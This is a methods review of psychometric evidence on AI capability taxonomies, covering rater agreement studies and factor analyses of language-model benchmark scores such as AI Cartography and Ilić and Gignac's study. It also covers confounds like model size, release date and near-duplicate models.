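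Demands could also appear to occur together because a rater forms an overall impression of an item's difficulty and then rates every capability higher on the harder items. Campbell and Fiske's approach suggests a check, with the two raters treated as two methods. The two models' ratings of working memory should correlate with each other more strongly than either model's ratings of working memory correlate with its own ratings of another capability, such as metacognition. The published figures allow only a rough comparison, but different capabilities within a group correlate at about 0.5 or more, while the two models' ratings of working memory correlate at 0.39. The models may therefore have agreed more about an item's overall difficulty than about which ability made it hard.

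### Recovering abilities that the researchers already knew

Recovery in the table is the correlation between true and estimated abilities across the 20 artificial agents that Prunty and colleagues used to choose the soft minimum.

When the simulated abilities were averaged on each item, recovery was worst for information integration, language and semantic memory, because nearly every item requires them and few items are left for comparison. Recovery of all three improved a lot under the soft minimum, a rule that gives the most weight to an agent's weakest ability. Recovery of instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76, the lowest of the eight. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation between agents unexplained. The researchers accepted this because the lowest correlation among the eight abilities was higher at this setting than at any other they tried.

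The simulation also showed that the model can fail to recover agents' overall levels. The model includes a constant that makes all items easier or harder. If each agent has its own constant, raising all eight of its abilities by one point and lowering the constant by one point leaves its predicted answers unchanged. The model still recovered the shape of each agent's profile well, at 0.92, but its estimates of the agents' overall levels correlated with the true levels at only 0.12. Giving all the agents a single shared constant raised this to 0.98. However, a system's level then has meaning only relative to the other systems in the same analysis, and adding or removing a system can shift all the levels.

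The simulation assumes that both the ratings and the rule for combining abilities are correct, so the recovery figures would be just as good if the ratings had nothing to do with what the items require.

The simulated abilities also covered a different range from the estimates for real systems. The artificial agents' semantic memory ranged from 1.81 to 4.26, but the estimates for five of the six real systems were between 5.73 and 6.34. For object permanence, the lowest artificial agent had 1.08, and the estimates for five of the six real systems were below that. The researchers drew the artificial abilities from a distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and their model assumes the same distribution for real systems, so an estimate of 6.34 is more than four standard deviations above that mean. Real systems apparently don't behave much like the simulated ones, so the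 recovery figures may not apply to them.

### When people do the rating

No person rated the 19,500 items. Prunty and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' judgments agreed with those of human experts. Their method builds on the ADeLe scales, for which there is a direct comparison of model and human judgments. Two other projects from 2026 asked people, with very different results.

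*A2Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sorts test items for models that control robots. One language model proposes a list of domains, another criticises it, and a third assigns the items. The software produced eight domains, such as spatial reasoning, physical and causal reasoning, and planning, and sorted 24,519 items from ten benchmarks into them. Only 19 items fitted none of the domains. Five experts then checked 100 items per domain. Their majority-vote labels agreed with the software's at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78, and the experts agreed with one another at 0.80.

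Both kappas are high, but they are likely to be too high because the experts started with labels suggested by GPT-4o and corrected the ones they thought were wrong. GPT-4o also made the software's own assignments. Zhang and colleagues call the review blind because the experts did not see those assignments, but the suggestions they saw came from the same model and were probably much the same. An expert who is unsure and leaves a suggestion alone counts as agreeing with the software and with every other expert who did likewise.

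The checking task may also have been fairly easy. For each domain, the experts saw a balanced mix of items that the software had classified as belonging or not belonging. A question about counting towels is easy to tell from one about planning. It is harder to classify an item that asks which movement a robot should make to close a drawer, because it could count as planning or as understanding what one can do with a drawer. A more demanding study would have experts choose among all eight domains without suggestions and report which pairs of domains they confused.

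*L2-Bench* tests how well language models help with teaching English as a second language. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) drew the 12 competencies in its taxonomy from five professional frameworks and refined them with experts. They also recruited 221 teachers, assessment specialists and other practitioners from 45 countries, who gave the tasks an average of 4.42 for authenticity and the marking criteria 4.18 for adequacy on a five-point scale.

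But individual practitioners agreed only weakly about which items deserved the high ratings. Each item had only about three raters, and between 27% and 33% of the variation in ratings came from some raters being consistently stricter than others. Edgell and colleagues argue that such disagreement is expected in a field where good teachers have different philosophies, and that averages over a whole competency are more trustworthy than ratings of single items. Both points are fair, but if practitioners disagree about what good feedback is, a model's score for "giving feedback" also depends on whose idea of feedback the marking criteria follow.

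The practitioners also judged whether individual answers met individual criteria. They agreed 89.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters, was only 0.362. Comparing this result with A2Eval's shows why evaluators correct for chance. If A2Eval's items were balanced, chance agreement would be about 50%, and its kappa of 0.78 would correspond to raw agreement of about 89%, almost the same as in L2-Bench. L2-Bench's much lower alpha implies chance agreement of about 84%, which happens when roughly nine in ten verdicts are the same. If nearly every answer passes, raters can usually agree without reading the answers. A low alpha in such cases doesn't prove that the raters are bad, because there are few failures to test whether they can recognize one.

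The bigger limitation is that nobody in the L2-Bench study had to say which competency a task belonged to. Edgell and colleagues take the high ratings in all 12 competencies as strong evidence that their construct is coherent. The ratings do support the content of the test, because practitioners recognised the tasks as real work, but they provide little evidence that the competencies are distinct from one another. For example, "Evaluate a student's performance" and "Give feedback" are separate competencies, but a teacher who found every task in both authentic would give the same ratings if the two were merged.

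### Agreement without a real ability

Even in a flawless study, near-perfect agreement among independent experts sorting items into domains would show only that another team could apply the definitions and get the same domain scores, not that the domains are distinct abilities. For example, two people could agree perfectly on which items in a battery mention food, and an evaluator could report a "food" score for every model, but nobody would expect that score to measure a separate ability to deal with food.

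Low agreement is more decisive in practice. If raters can't apply a domain's definition consistently, its score will change with the rater. There's little point in asking whether the score measures something real until someone rewrites the definition or finds items that show the ability more clearly.

Raters may also agree on ratings that don't apply to AI systems. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics describe what a task demands of a person, and that an AI system may do the task another way. For instance, human programmers rely heavily on planning and practised skills, but the researchers suggest that AI systems often succeed at coding through statistical pattern matching. Two raters could then correctly agree that a coding item requires a great deal of planning from people, even though the system under test solves it with little planning.

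Two language models used as raters may also make the same mistakes if they learned from much of the same text. For example, both might rate any long item as demanding on working memory, even when the answer is in the first line. Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems that the Cambridge study profiled. If it misses the trick in a question, it may rate the question as easy and then get it wrong, and the statistical model will attribute the error to some other ability.

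When two models make the same mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy. Suppose each rating is the sum of the item's true demand, an error both models share and an error specific to the model, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The two models' ratings would correlate at 0.80, about the same as for the best capability in the Cambridge study, but each would correlate with the true demand at only 0.63. Averaging the two, as Prunty and colleagues do, raises this to 0.67, because averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. Averaging a thousand such models would raise it only to 0.71. A few hundred ratings by people would help more, since people are less likely to make the same mistakes.

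## Whether scores group by domain: factor-analytic studies

To find out whether models' scores group by domain, an evaluator needs results from many models on many tests. Agreement among raters can't show this. With factor analysis, the evaluator can examine all the correlations between tests at once and check whether they are stronger within domains than between them.

### Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis

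In an exploratory factor analysis, the evaluator doesn't specify in advance which tests belong together. The usual steps are:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests across the models.
2. Decide how many factors (underlying abilities) to look for. One method, parallel analysis, randomly reorders each test's scores many times, which destroys any real relation between tests. The evaluator keeps only the factors that are stronger than those in the scrambled data.
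3. Find the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations.
4. Choose among the many tables of loadings that do this equally well, usually by looking for something close to Thurstone's simple structure. This step is called rotation, and some kinds of rotation allow the factors to correlate with each other.
5. See which tests load on each factor, and name it.

The last step, naming each factor, is a matter of judgment. A factor that raises scores on both word problems and logic puzzles could be "reasoning" or "careful reading".

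A confirmatory analysis starts from the taxonomy instead. The evaluator decides which tests load on which factor, fixes all other loadings at zero, and lets a computer estimate the rest. The result implies a particular table of correlations:

Σ = LΦLᵀ + Θ

Σ is the implied table, L holds the loadings (Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped), Φ holds the correlations between factors, and Θ holds the variance in each test that the factors don't explain. The evaluator then compares Σ with the correlations in the data.

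In the earlier example, two mathematics tests and two history tests correlate at 0.8 within each subject and 0.4 across subjects. A two-domain structure reproduces these correlations if each test loads at 0.89 on its own subject and the subjects correlate at 0.5. The implied correlation is 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8, within a subject, and 0.89 × 0.5 × 0.89, or about 0.4, across subjects. A one-domain structure can't reproduce these correlations, because its least-squares fit gives every test a loading of 0.73. This implies a correlation of 0.53 between every pair of tests, which is too low within subjects and too high across them.

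A structure can fail this comparison only if there are more correlations than numbers to estimate. With three tests, there are three correlations and a single factor has three loadings, so one ability could reproduce the correlations in the earlier three-test example. With four tests, there are six correlations and four loadings, which leaves two spare correlations, called degrees of freedom.

### Fit statistics and evidence against a taxonomy

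No structure matches real data exactly, so researchers use fit statistics to judge whether it comes close enough. Two common ones are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

χ² measures the total gap between the implied and observed correlations and grows with N, the number of AI models in the sample. df is the degrees of freedom. The subscript 0 marks a baseline structure in which no two tests correlate. RMSEA is therefore a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is best. CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the proposed structure removes, and 1 is best.

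Under the conventions Kearns cites, a structure is acceptable if its CFI is at least 0.90 and its RMSEA is at most 0.10, and excellent if its CFI is at least 0.95 and its RMSEA is at most 0.06. Some researchers accept an RMSEA only up to 0.08.

Several results would count against a taxonomy. Tests of planning might fail to load on a common factor. The planning and reasoning factors might correlate at 0.98, so that hardly any AI model is better at one than at the other. The taxonomy's structure might fit the scores badly, or fit only with impossible estimates such as a negative variance. It might also fit no better than a structure that assigns tests to domains at random.

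Bad fit is stronger evidence against a taxonomy than good fit is for it, because quite different structures can imply nearly the same correlations.

### Three factors from 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out what they believed was the first study of this kind on language models. (Burnell is also the first author of Google DeepMind's ten-faculty taxonomy, published three years later.) They used published scores for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. The models are long obsolete, and the best at reasoning were two versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

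The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and an exploratory analysis produced three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. The factors correlated weakly to moderately with each other, at between 0.22 and 0.51.

Before the analysis, Burnell labelled each task with the main ability it tests, much as an evaluator assigns a primary domain. For each label, the table shows the factor on which its tasks loaded most strongly.

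| Label | Number of tasks | Comprehension factor | Language modelling factor | Reasoning factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of any kind | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Comprehension | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Language modelling | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Domain knowledge | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The factors match three of the labels fairly well, but knowledge has no factor of its own. Both tasks labelled as deductive reasoning loaded more strongly on another factor than on the reasoning factor, so the reasoning factor seems to cover mathematics and finding patterns more than logic.

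The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected this because they were estimating 81 loadings from only 29 models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and found nearly the same groups. The agreement makes the choice of method less of a concern, but it doesn't show whether a different 29 models would have produced the same factors.

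There is some reason to doubt the reasoning factor, because two models dominate it. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above the average, and no other model scored above 1.04. Any tasks on which those two models did exceptionally well would correlate, even if the tasks had nothing else in common. The language modelling factor may also partly reflect how the researchers scored the tasks. At least three of its four main tasks use the same measure of how well a model predicts text, while most of the other tasks require an answer.

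### Human-style domains in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023) tested a taxonomy on a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They assigned 12 tests to four domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, three to each. They expected a factor for each domain and a general factor above all four.

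The estimated variances of two domain factors were negative, so the solution was meaningless. The correlations in the table suggest why. Each is an average of the published correlations between tests in the same domain (on the diagonal) or in two different domains (off the diagonal).

| | Reasoning | Mathematical knowledge | Reading | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | **0.55** | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
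| Mathematical knowledge | | **0.67** | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reading | | | **0.91** | 0.93 |
| General knowledge | | | | **0.98** |

If the four domains were distinct, each figure on the diagonal would be the largest in its row and column. This is true only of general knowledge. The reasoning tests correlated less with each other than with the tests of any other domain. HellaSwag, a reasoning test that involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, both of which consist of math problems.

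Scores on short tests vary more by chance, which lowers their correlations with other tests, and one of the reasoning tests had only 51 items. But after correcting for this, the reasoning tests have an average correlation of only 0.61 with each other, compared with 0.81 with the knowledge tests.

These results undermine this way of sorting the 12 tests more than they undermine the four domains, because the tests were not designed to measure those domains. Nine of the 12 came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. The two history tests counted as reading tests because their questions include long passages, although a model could answer some of the questions from knowledge of history.

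After the planned structure failed, Ilić and Gignac explored the data and arrived at one with these parts:

- a general factor on which all 12 tests load, at 0.81 on average
- a narrower factor for knowledge and reading tests, with an average loading of 0.50
- three extra links between pairs of tests: HellaSwag with the reading test Winogrande, European with US history, and two sets of mathematics questions with each other

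The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance (the average of its squared loadings). The final χ² was 250.42 with 44 degrees of freedom, which gives an RMSEA of √[(250.42 − 44) / (44 × 590)], or 0.089. The CFI was 0.984. The RMSEA exceeds Ilić and Gignac's limit of 0.08, but they accepted the structure because another fit statistic was very good. They added the third link because the data suggested it, so the good fit should be checked on new models.

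Later papers describe this result in ways that are easy to misread. Kearns calls the final structure a "two-factor model", which is a fair count of the factors but omits the three links. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac organised their benchmarks into four broad categories, but does not mention that the four-category structure failed. A reader could conclude that Ilić and Gignac had confirmed four human-style domains in language models, when they found no separate factor for either reasoning or mathematics.

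### The general factor in newer models

People's scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. These correlations are typically about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac's tests of AI models correlated at 0.73 on average.

The general factor was at least as strong in a more recent study. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

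This analysis does not support sorting the ten benchmarks into several domains. But ten benchmarks are too few to test many domains properly, and Haznitrama and colleagues suspect the benchmarks are the problem. They built their own battery, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular abilities in people. Raven's matrices require finding the rule behind a grid of patterns. In a spatial working memory test, the model must search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any it should rule out. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes.

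Across the ten models tested, the overall score on the battery correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. So although the battery was designed around specific abilities, it ranked the models in much the same order as ordinary benchmarks.

Haznitrama and colleagues also paired each test with an outside benchmark that should require the same ability:

| Test in the battery | Outside benchmark | Correlation | Models |
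|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices, as images | ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar visual puzzles) | 0.87 | 6 |
| Spatial working memory, hard text version | Questions about a passage split into single words | 0.43 | 10 |
| Card sorting, hard text version | Switching between tasks in a conversation | 0.24 | 10 |

The Raven's result is the most promising evidence for a separate domain. The image version correlated at 0.87 with another test of abstract visual reasoning but at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks, which is the pattern expected of convergent and discriminant evidence. With so few models, though, both figures are very uncertain. The 0.87 comes from six models and is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.99. If the 0.09 comes from all ten models, the true correlation could be as high as 0.7.

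The other two correlations could easily be due to chance. Haznitrama and colleagues explain them by saying the outside benchmarks are less demanding, since a card-sorting test requires repeated rule changes while the task-switching benchmark has one switch per item. That is plausible, but one could explain away a failed prediction for any domain in the same way.

Models also did worse with images than with text on all three tests. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one image version of the working memory test and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. If an evaluator used only image versions, scores on the three tests might therefore correlate because all three require vision.

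The general factor may also be changing as companies train models in new ways. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the strongest component explained 90% of the variance. On four benchmarks, that component explained 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. If this continued, separate domain scores would become more informative. But the first group had only eight models and the second had four.

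Krakauer also removed the strongest component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one, but the negative average is mostly a result of arithmetic. When five tests load about equally on a component, removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model that scores above expectation on one test must score below it on others. This alone makes the average correlation about −0.25.

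The remaining positive correlations paired MATH, a set of competition problems, with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also paired GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with HumanEval, a programming test. The two mathematics benchmarks therefore fell into different groups, which is some evidence against a mathematics domain. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 among earlier models to 0.13 among later ones, so these groups may not last.

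### Six structures for more than 4,000 models

The largest study compares several structures on the same data. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used answers from 4,287 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard has six benchmarks with 20,743 items between them:

- **IFEval:** following instructions that a program can check
- **BBH:** 23 varied tasks chosen because they were hard for models
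- **MATH Level 5:** the hardest problems in MATH
- **GPQA:** graduate-level science questions
- **MuSR:** reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries
- **MMLU-Pro:** a harder version of MMLU

Hardy and colleagues analysed answers to individual items, which the earlier studies did not. Fitting a structure to all the items at once would have taken too much computing, so they drew a small random sample from each benchmark, fitted six alternative structures to the sampled items, and repeated this 400 times.

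The structures differ in how they explain the correlations between items. In the simplest, each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others. At the other extreme, every item measures one general ability. Two structures lie between these. In one, the six benchmark abilities correlate freely. In the other, a general ability influences all six and affects the items only through them.

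The last two are versions of the bifactor structure, in which every item depends directly on both a general factor and one specific factor:

y = λ_g × g + λ_s × s + e

g is the model's level on the general factor, s is its level on the specific factor for the item's benchmark, the two λs are the item's loadings, and e is what remains. Because answers are scored as right or wrong, y is an underlying tendency to answer correctly. In the standard bifactor structure, all the factors are uncorrelated, so s describes how much better or worse a model does on a benchmark than its general level would predict. If an item loads at 0.7 on g and 0.3 on s, the general factor explains 49% of its variance, the specific factor explains 9%, and the remaining 42% is unique to the item. The final structure allows the specific factors to correlate with each other.

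Hardy and colleagues also tested how well each structure predicts answers left out of the fitting. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The RMSEA values below come from the current version of the paper, which corrects copying errors in an earlier one. The last two columns show the results after the researchers shuffled items between benchmarks.

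| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | AUROC on held-out answers | RMSEA, shuffled | CFI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.090 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| One general factor | 0.059 | 0.76 | 0.90 | Same | Same |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.059 | 0.78 |
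| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.058 | 0.80 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.043 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.049 | 0.87 |

Six unrelated factors can't explain the correlations, which counts against treating benchmarks as independent measurements. The other five structures all have an RMSEA below the strict limit of 0.06, but none reaches even the lenient CFI limit of 0.90. Hardy and colleagues point out that the usual limits come from simulations with a few hundred people and fewer than 30 items, so they may not suit a study of thousands of models. That is a good reason to compare the structures with each other, but it also means the study doesn't show that any of them fits well in absolute terms.

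Hardy and colleagues prefer the standard bifactor structure, although the version with correlated specific factors fits the data better. They consider the more flexible version prone to overfitting because it predicted held-out answers much less accurately.

The prediction results are somewhat strange, however. Six correlated factors require only nine more parameters than a general factor acting through six benchmark factors, yet their AUROC is 0.73 rather than 0.94, and in the typical sample it was 0.55, which is close to guessing. Nine extra parameters shouldn't lower AUROC this much with data from thousands of models, so part of the drop may come from difficulty in estimating the models' scores. The held-out check also can't distinguish the bifactor structure from six unrelated factors, since both reach 0.95. A model's other answers on MMLU-Pro, for example, already reflect both its general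 and its specific ability, so predicting its held-out answers there doesn't require separating the two.

#### Shuffling items between benchmarks

A structure with more loadings will usually fit better even if its groups are meaningless. To measure this effect, Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned the sampled items to six groups of the same sizes as the real ones and refitted the structures. If benchmark membership matters, the structures should fit worse with the random groups.

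Shuffling items across benchmarks made the bifactor model fit worse, but perhaps less than one would hope. Moving from one general factor to the bifactor structure raises CFI from 0.760 to 0.843 with the real benchmarks and to 0.797 with the shuffled ones, so nearly half of the improvement doesn't depend on which benchmark an item belongs to. RMSEA, which penalises extra loadings more heavily, is more favourable to the real groups. It improves from 0.059 to 0.049 with the real benchmarks and only to 0.058 with the shuffled ones. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly explain the pattern that remains after removing the general factor.

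Evaluators could use the same control on a capability taxonomy by randomly reassigning whole tests to domains and checking whether the real assignment fits clearly better than the random ones.

#### Benchmarks are not cognitive domains

Each specific factor in this study is whatever the items in one benchmark share beyond general ability, so the bifactor result is not evidence for domains such as reasoning or knowledge. The MATH factor could reflect mathematical skill, the required answer format, or the leak of the benchmark's questions into some models' training data. BBH contains 23 different tasks, so it is hard to say what ability its factor would represent.

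Several of the leaderboard's benchmarks arguably involve reasoning, but none of the six structures groups them together, so the study doesn't test whether they share a distinct reasoning ability.

Some of the specific factors are also hard to measure. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated scores that isn't noise. When Hardy and colleagues gave each benchmark its own unrelated factor, the typical reliability for MMLU-Pro was 0.69. In the bifactor structure it fell to 0.29, because most of what the MMLU-Pro items had in common was general ability. Reliability was also below 0.30 for the specific factors for BBH, GPQA and MuSR, but it was 0.68 for IFEval and 0.62 for MATH. Each sample contained only a few items from each benchmark, so the full benchmarks would give more reliable scores. Still, the contrast suggests instruction following and mathematics are the best candidates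 here for separate reporting.

There is some further evidence that instruction following is partly separate from general ability. Models that the leaderboard lists as using a chat template, a fixed format for conversations, scored 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor and 0.22 lower on the general factor, on scales where a standard deviation is roughly 1. The analysis accounted for model size and who submitted each model. It wasn't an experiment, so developers who use chat templates may differ in other ways, but a difference this large would be surprising if IFEval measured only general ability.

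### Leftover links between items

Factor analysis assumes that once we know a model's levels on the factors, whether it gets one item right tells us nothing more about whether it gets another right. This assumption is called local independence. Two questions about the same passage often violate it, since a model that misreads the passage is likely to get both wrong.

Hardy and colleagues checked for violations by calculating how much each structure's fit would improve if they allowed an extra link between a particular pair of items. They found unexplained links under all six structures, including links between items from different benchmarks. The structures generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks correlate.

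Such links can come from a trait that the structure leaves out. Suppose some models tend to ignore instructions about how to present an answer, and two items from different benchmarks each load at 0.4 on this tendency. The items will correlate by an extra 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4), even if one tests algebra and the other tests biology. If the structure has no factor for following formats, this extra correlation will appear as a leftover link or make the general factor look stronger than it is.

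Leftover links between items can also make a test look more precise than it is, since ten items that share a quirk provide less information than ten independent ones. A bifactor structure may hide this problem by treating the shared quirk as a specific ability. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor structures are known to do this with human data and also tend to exaggerate the general factor. Nobody had yet studied whether they do the same with data from language models.

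### Reporting domain scores when one factor dominates

A strong general factor means that models that do well in one domain usually do well in the others, so ten domain scores provide much less information about how models rank than ten independent scores would. Scores could rise together because models differ in size or because the sample mixes very weak and very strong models, so a general factor doesn't show that one mechanism produces all the scores.

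A single general factor can explain models' scores even when every model is much better at one domain than another. Suppose five models score 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 on reading and 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 on planning. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variance, but a company that needs a planner would still want to see both scores. Even when domains aren't statistically distinct abilities, reporting scores by domain is useful for finding weaknesses that all models share, which factor analysis can't detect.

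The variance outside the general factor can also matter. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor left about 34% of the variance unexplained, and very little of that was chance, since the typical test had a reliability of 0.97. The standard deviation on a test averaged about 20 percentage points, so a model's score would typically differ by about 12 points (20 × √0.344) from what its general level predicts. A difference of that size is enough to change which model a buyer should choose, although it could reflect quirks of a particular test rather than a whole domain.

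Readers of a domain profile mostly care about differences, such as whether a model is better at reading than at mathematics. The reliability of the difference between two scores with equal variances is

(average reliability of the two tests − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

Ilić and Gignac's European history test and their test of law and ethics have an average reliability of 0.965 and correlate at 0.94. The gap between the two scores therefore has a reliability of 0.42, so more than half of its variation is noise, even though each score is very reliable by itself. HellaSwag and GSM8K each have a reliability of 0.99 and correlate at 0.58, so the gap between their scores has a reliability of 0.98. The evaluator could report that gap with confidence, but a single reasoning score would have hidden it, because both tests belonged to the reasoning domain.

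Replacing the domain scores with one overall average wouldn't solve the problem either. Hardy and colleagues compared models' leaderboard ranks with their ranks on the general factor, after adjusting for model size, training type and submitter. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor. An average score combines general ability, specific skills and quirks of the chosen benchmarks, and the quirks matter most when a buyer is choosing between the few best models.

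When the data have a strong general factor, evaluators should therefore publish domain scores as descriptions of performance on particular tests, along with the correlations between the scores and the reliability of the differences between them. A claim that a model has a distinct strength in planning needs more evidence. At a minimum, two or more independently written planning tests should still correlate after accounting for the general factor, and grouping the planning tests together should fit the data better than grouping tests at random.

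## What else makes scores on different domains rise together

Scores on tests of reasoning, history and planning could rise together across AI models simply because some models are larger or newer than others, or because some are near-copies of one another. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Separate factors are no safer to interpret than a general factor, because tests of a single ability can split into two groups if some are much harder than others.

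### Model size and training compute

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models usually take more computation to train, and both size and computation tend to raise scores on almost every test. The partial correlation shows how much of the correlation between tests a and b remains after we remove what size, n, predicts about each:

remaining correlation = (r_ab − r_an × r_bn) / √[(1 − r_an²)(1 − r_bn²)]

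Suppose two tests correlate at 0.64 and size explains 30% of the variation in each. Then r_an × r_bn is 0.30, and the correlation after controlling for size is (0.64 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 0.49. In real data, Kearns found that controlling for size lowered the average correlation between 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Model size and a general ability can both be part of the explanation, though. Scores would correlate whether extra parameters improved one ability that every test uses or twenty unrelated abilities at the same time.

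Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put a few abilities between compute and scores. A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from size or training compute, and researchers normally have to train a series of models to fit one. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 existing models from 21 families, such as the Llama 2 models of different sizes. For a model in family f,

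S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

C is the model's training compute and S is the list of its ability levels. θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently the model family turns compute into ability. A weighted sum of the abilities, passed through a logistic function, predicts performance on a more complex task.

They calculated S with principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variance as possible. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80%, and the first three captured about 97%. Within each family, log compute explained over 90% of the variation in the first component. Small and large Llama 2 models therefore score differently on these benchmarks mostly because of compute, while two families can differ at the same compute because of their data and training methods.

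### Release date and training data

Companies often don't publish the size of their best models, so researchers use release dates instead. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything, which is enough to make scores on almost any two tests correlate.

Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores over time on each of five benchmarks. Scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on the general-knowledge test MMLU and by 34 on the competition problems in MATH, and release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. Removing these trends lowered the strongest component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The correlations between all ten pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, so the shared trend explains only part of the general factor.

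*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar analysis of newer models, using a July 2026 leaderboard with complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting). Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, removing the effect of date lowered the first factor's share of the three factors' combined variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be zero.

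Zhu also had training compute for 58 models. Removing the effect of date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu attributes this to later models also being larger, so that date and compute carry much of the same information. With 58 models, the difference could also be noise.

A date-adjusted score shows how a model compares with others released around the same time, which is what a buyer choosing between two recent models needs to know. It doesn't show how capable the model is overall, because adjusting for release date removes the gains from real progress in data, methods and computing power.

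Krakauer also suggests that scores correlate because companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. The overlap alone can't produce correlations, because they come from differences between models, and text that every model shares can't explain those differences. But a company that adds thousands of textbooks to its training data might raise its model's physics and history scores together, and a leak containing the answers to several benchmarks would have the same effect. Krakauer doesn't test this explanation, and testing it would require details of training data that companies rarely publish.

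### Which models are in the sample

Anyone can take a freely available model, train it a little more and submit it to a public leaderboard as a new entry. Suppose a leaderboard has two mathematics tests and two history tests, and its entries are a thousand descendants of a model that is good at mathematics and bad at history and a thousand descendants of a model with the opposite strengths. Scores on the two mathematics tests will correlate almost perfectly, as will scores on the two history tests. Factor analysis will then show two very clear domains, even though the sample is effectively only two models.

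Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates for this reason, and Zhu reran the analysis with one row for each base model. The number of models with complete scores fell only from 96 to 89, but the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Because the share changed so much after such a small change in the sample, it is a poor basis for deciding how many domains to report.

Kearns points out that public models aren't a representative sample if companies release only those that do well in internal tests. This selection can hide a general factor. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.6 across all the models a company trains, and the company releases only the half with the highest average. If the abilities follow a normal distribution, they will correlate at only about 0.18 among the released models, because a model that is weak in one has to be strong in the other to be released. Two unrelated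 abilities would correlate at about −0.47 after the same selection. A company that releases a model only if it beats its predecessor on every test would instead help create a general factor.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test is saturated when most models score close to the maximum. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older benchmarks were more likely to be. Suppose models' true scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance adds error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The test's reliability is 400/404, or 0.99. If the models improve until the standard deviation of their true scores is only about 2 points, the reliability falls to about 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8 with another test falls to about 0.57, even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

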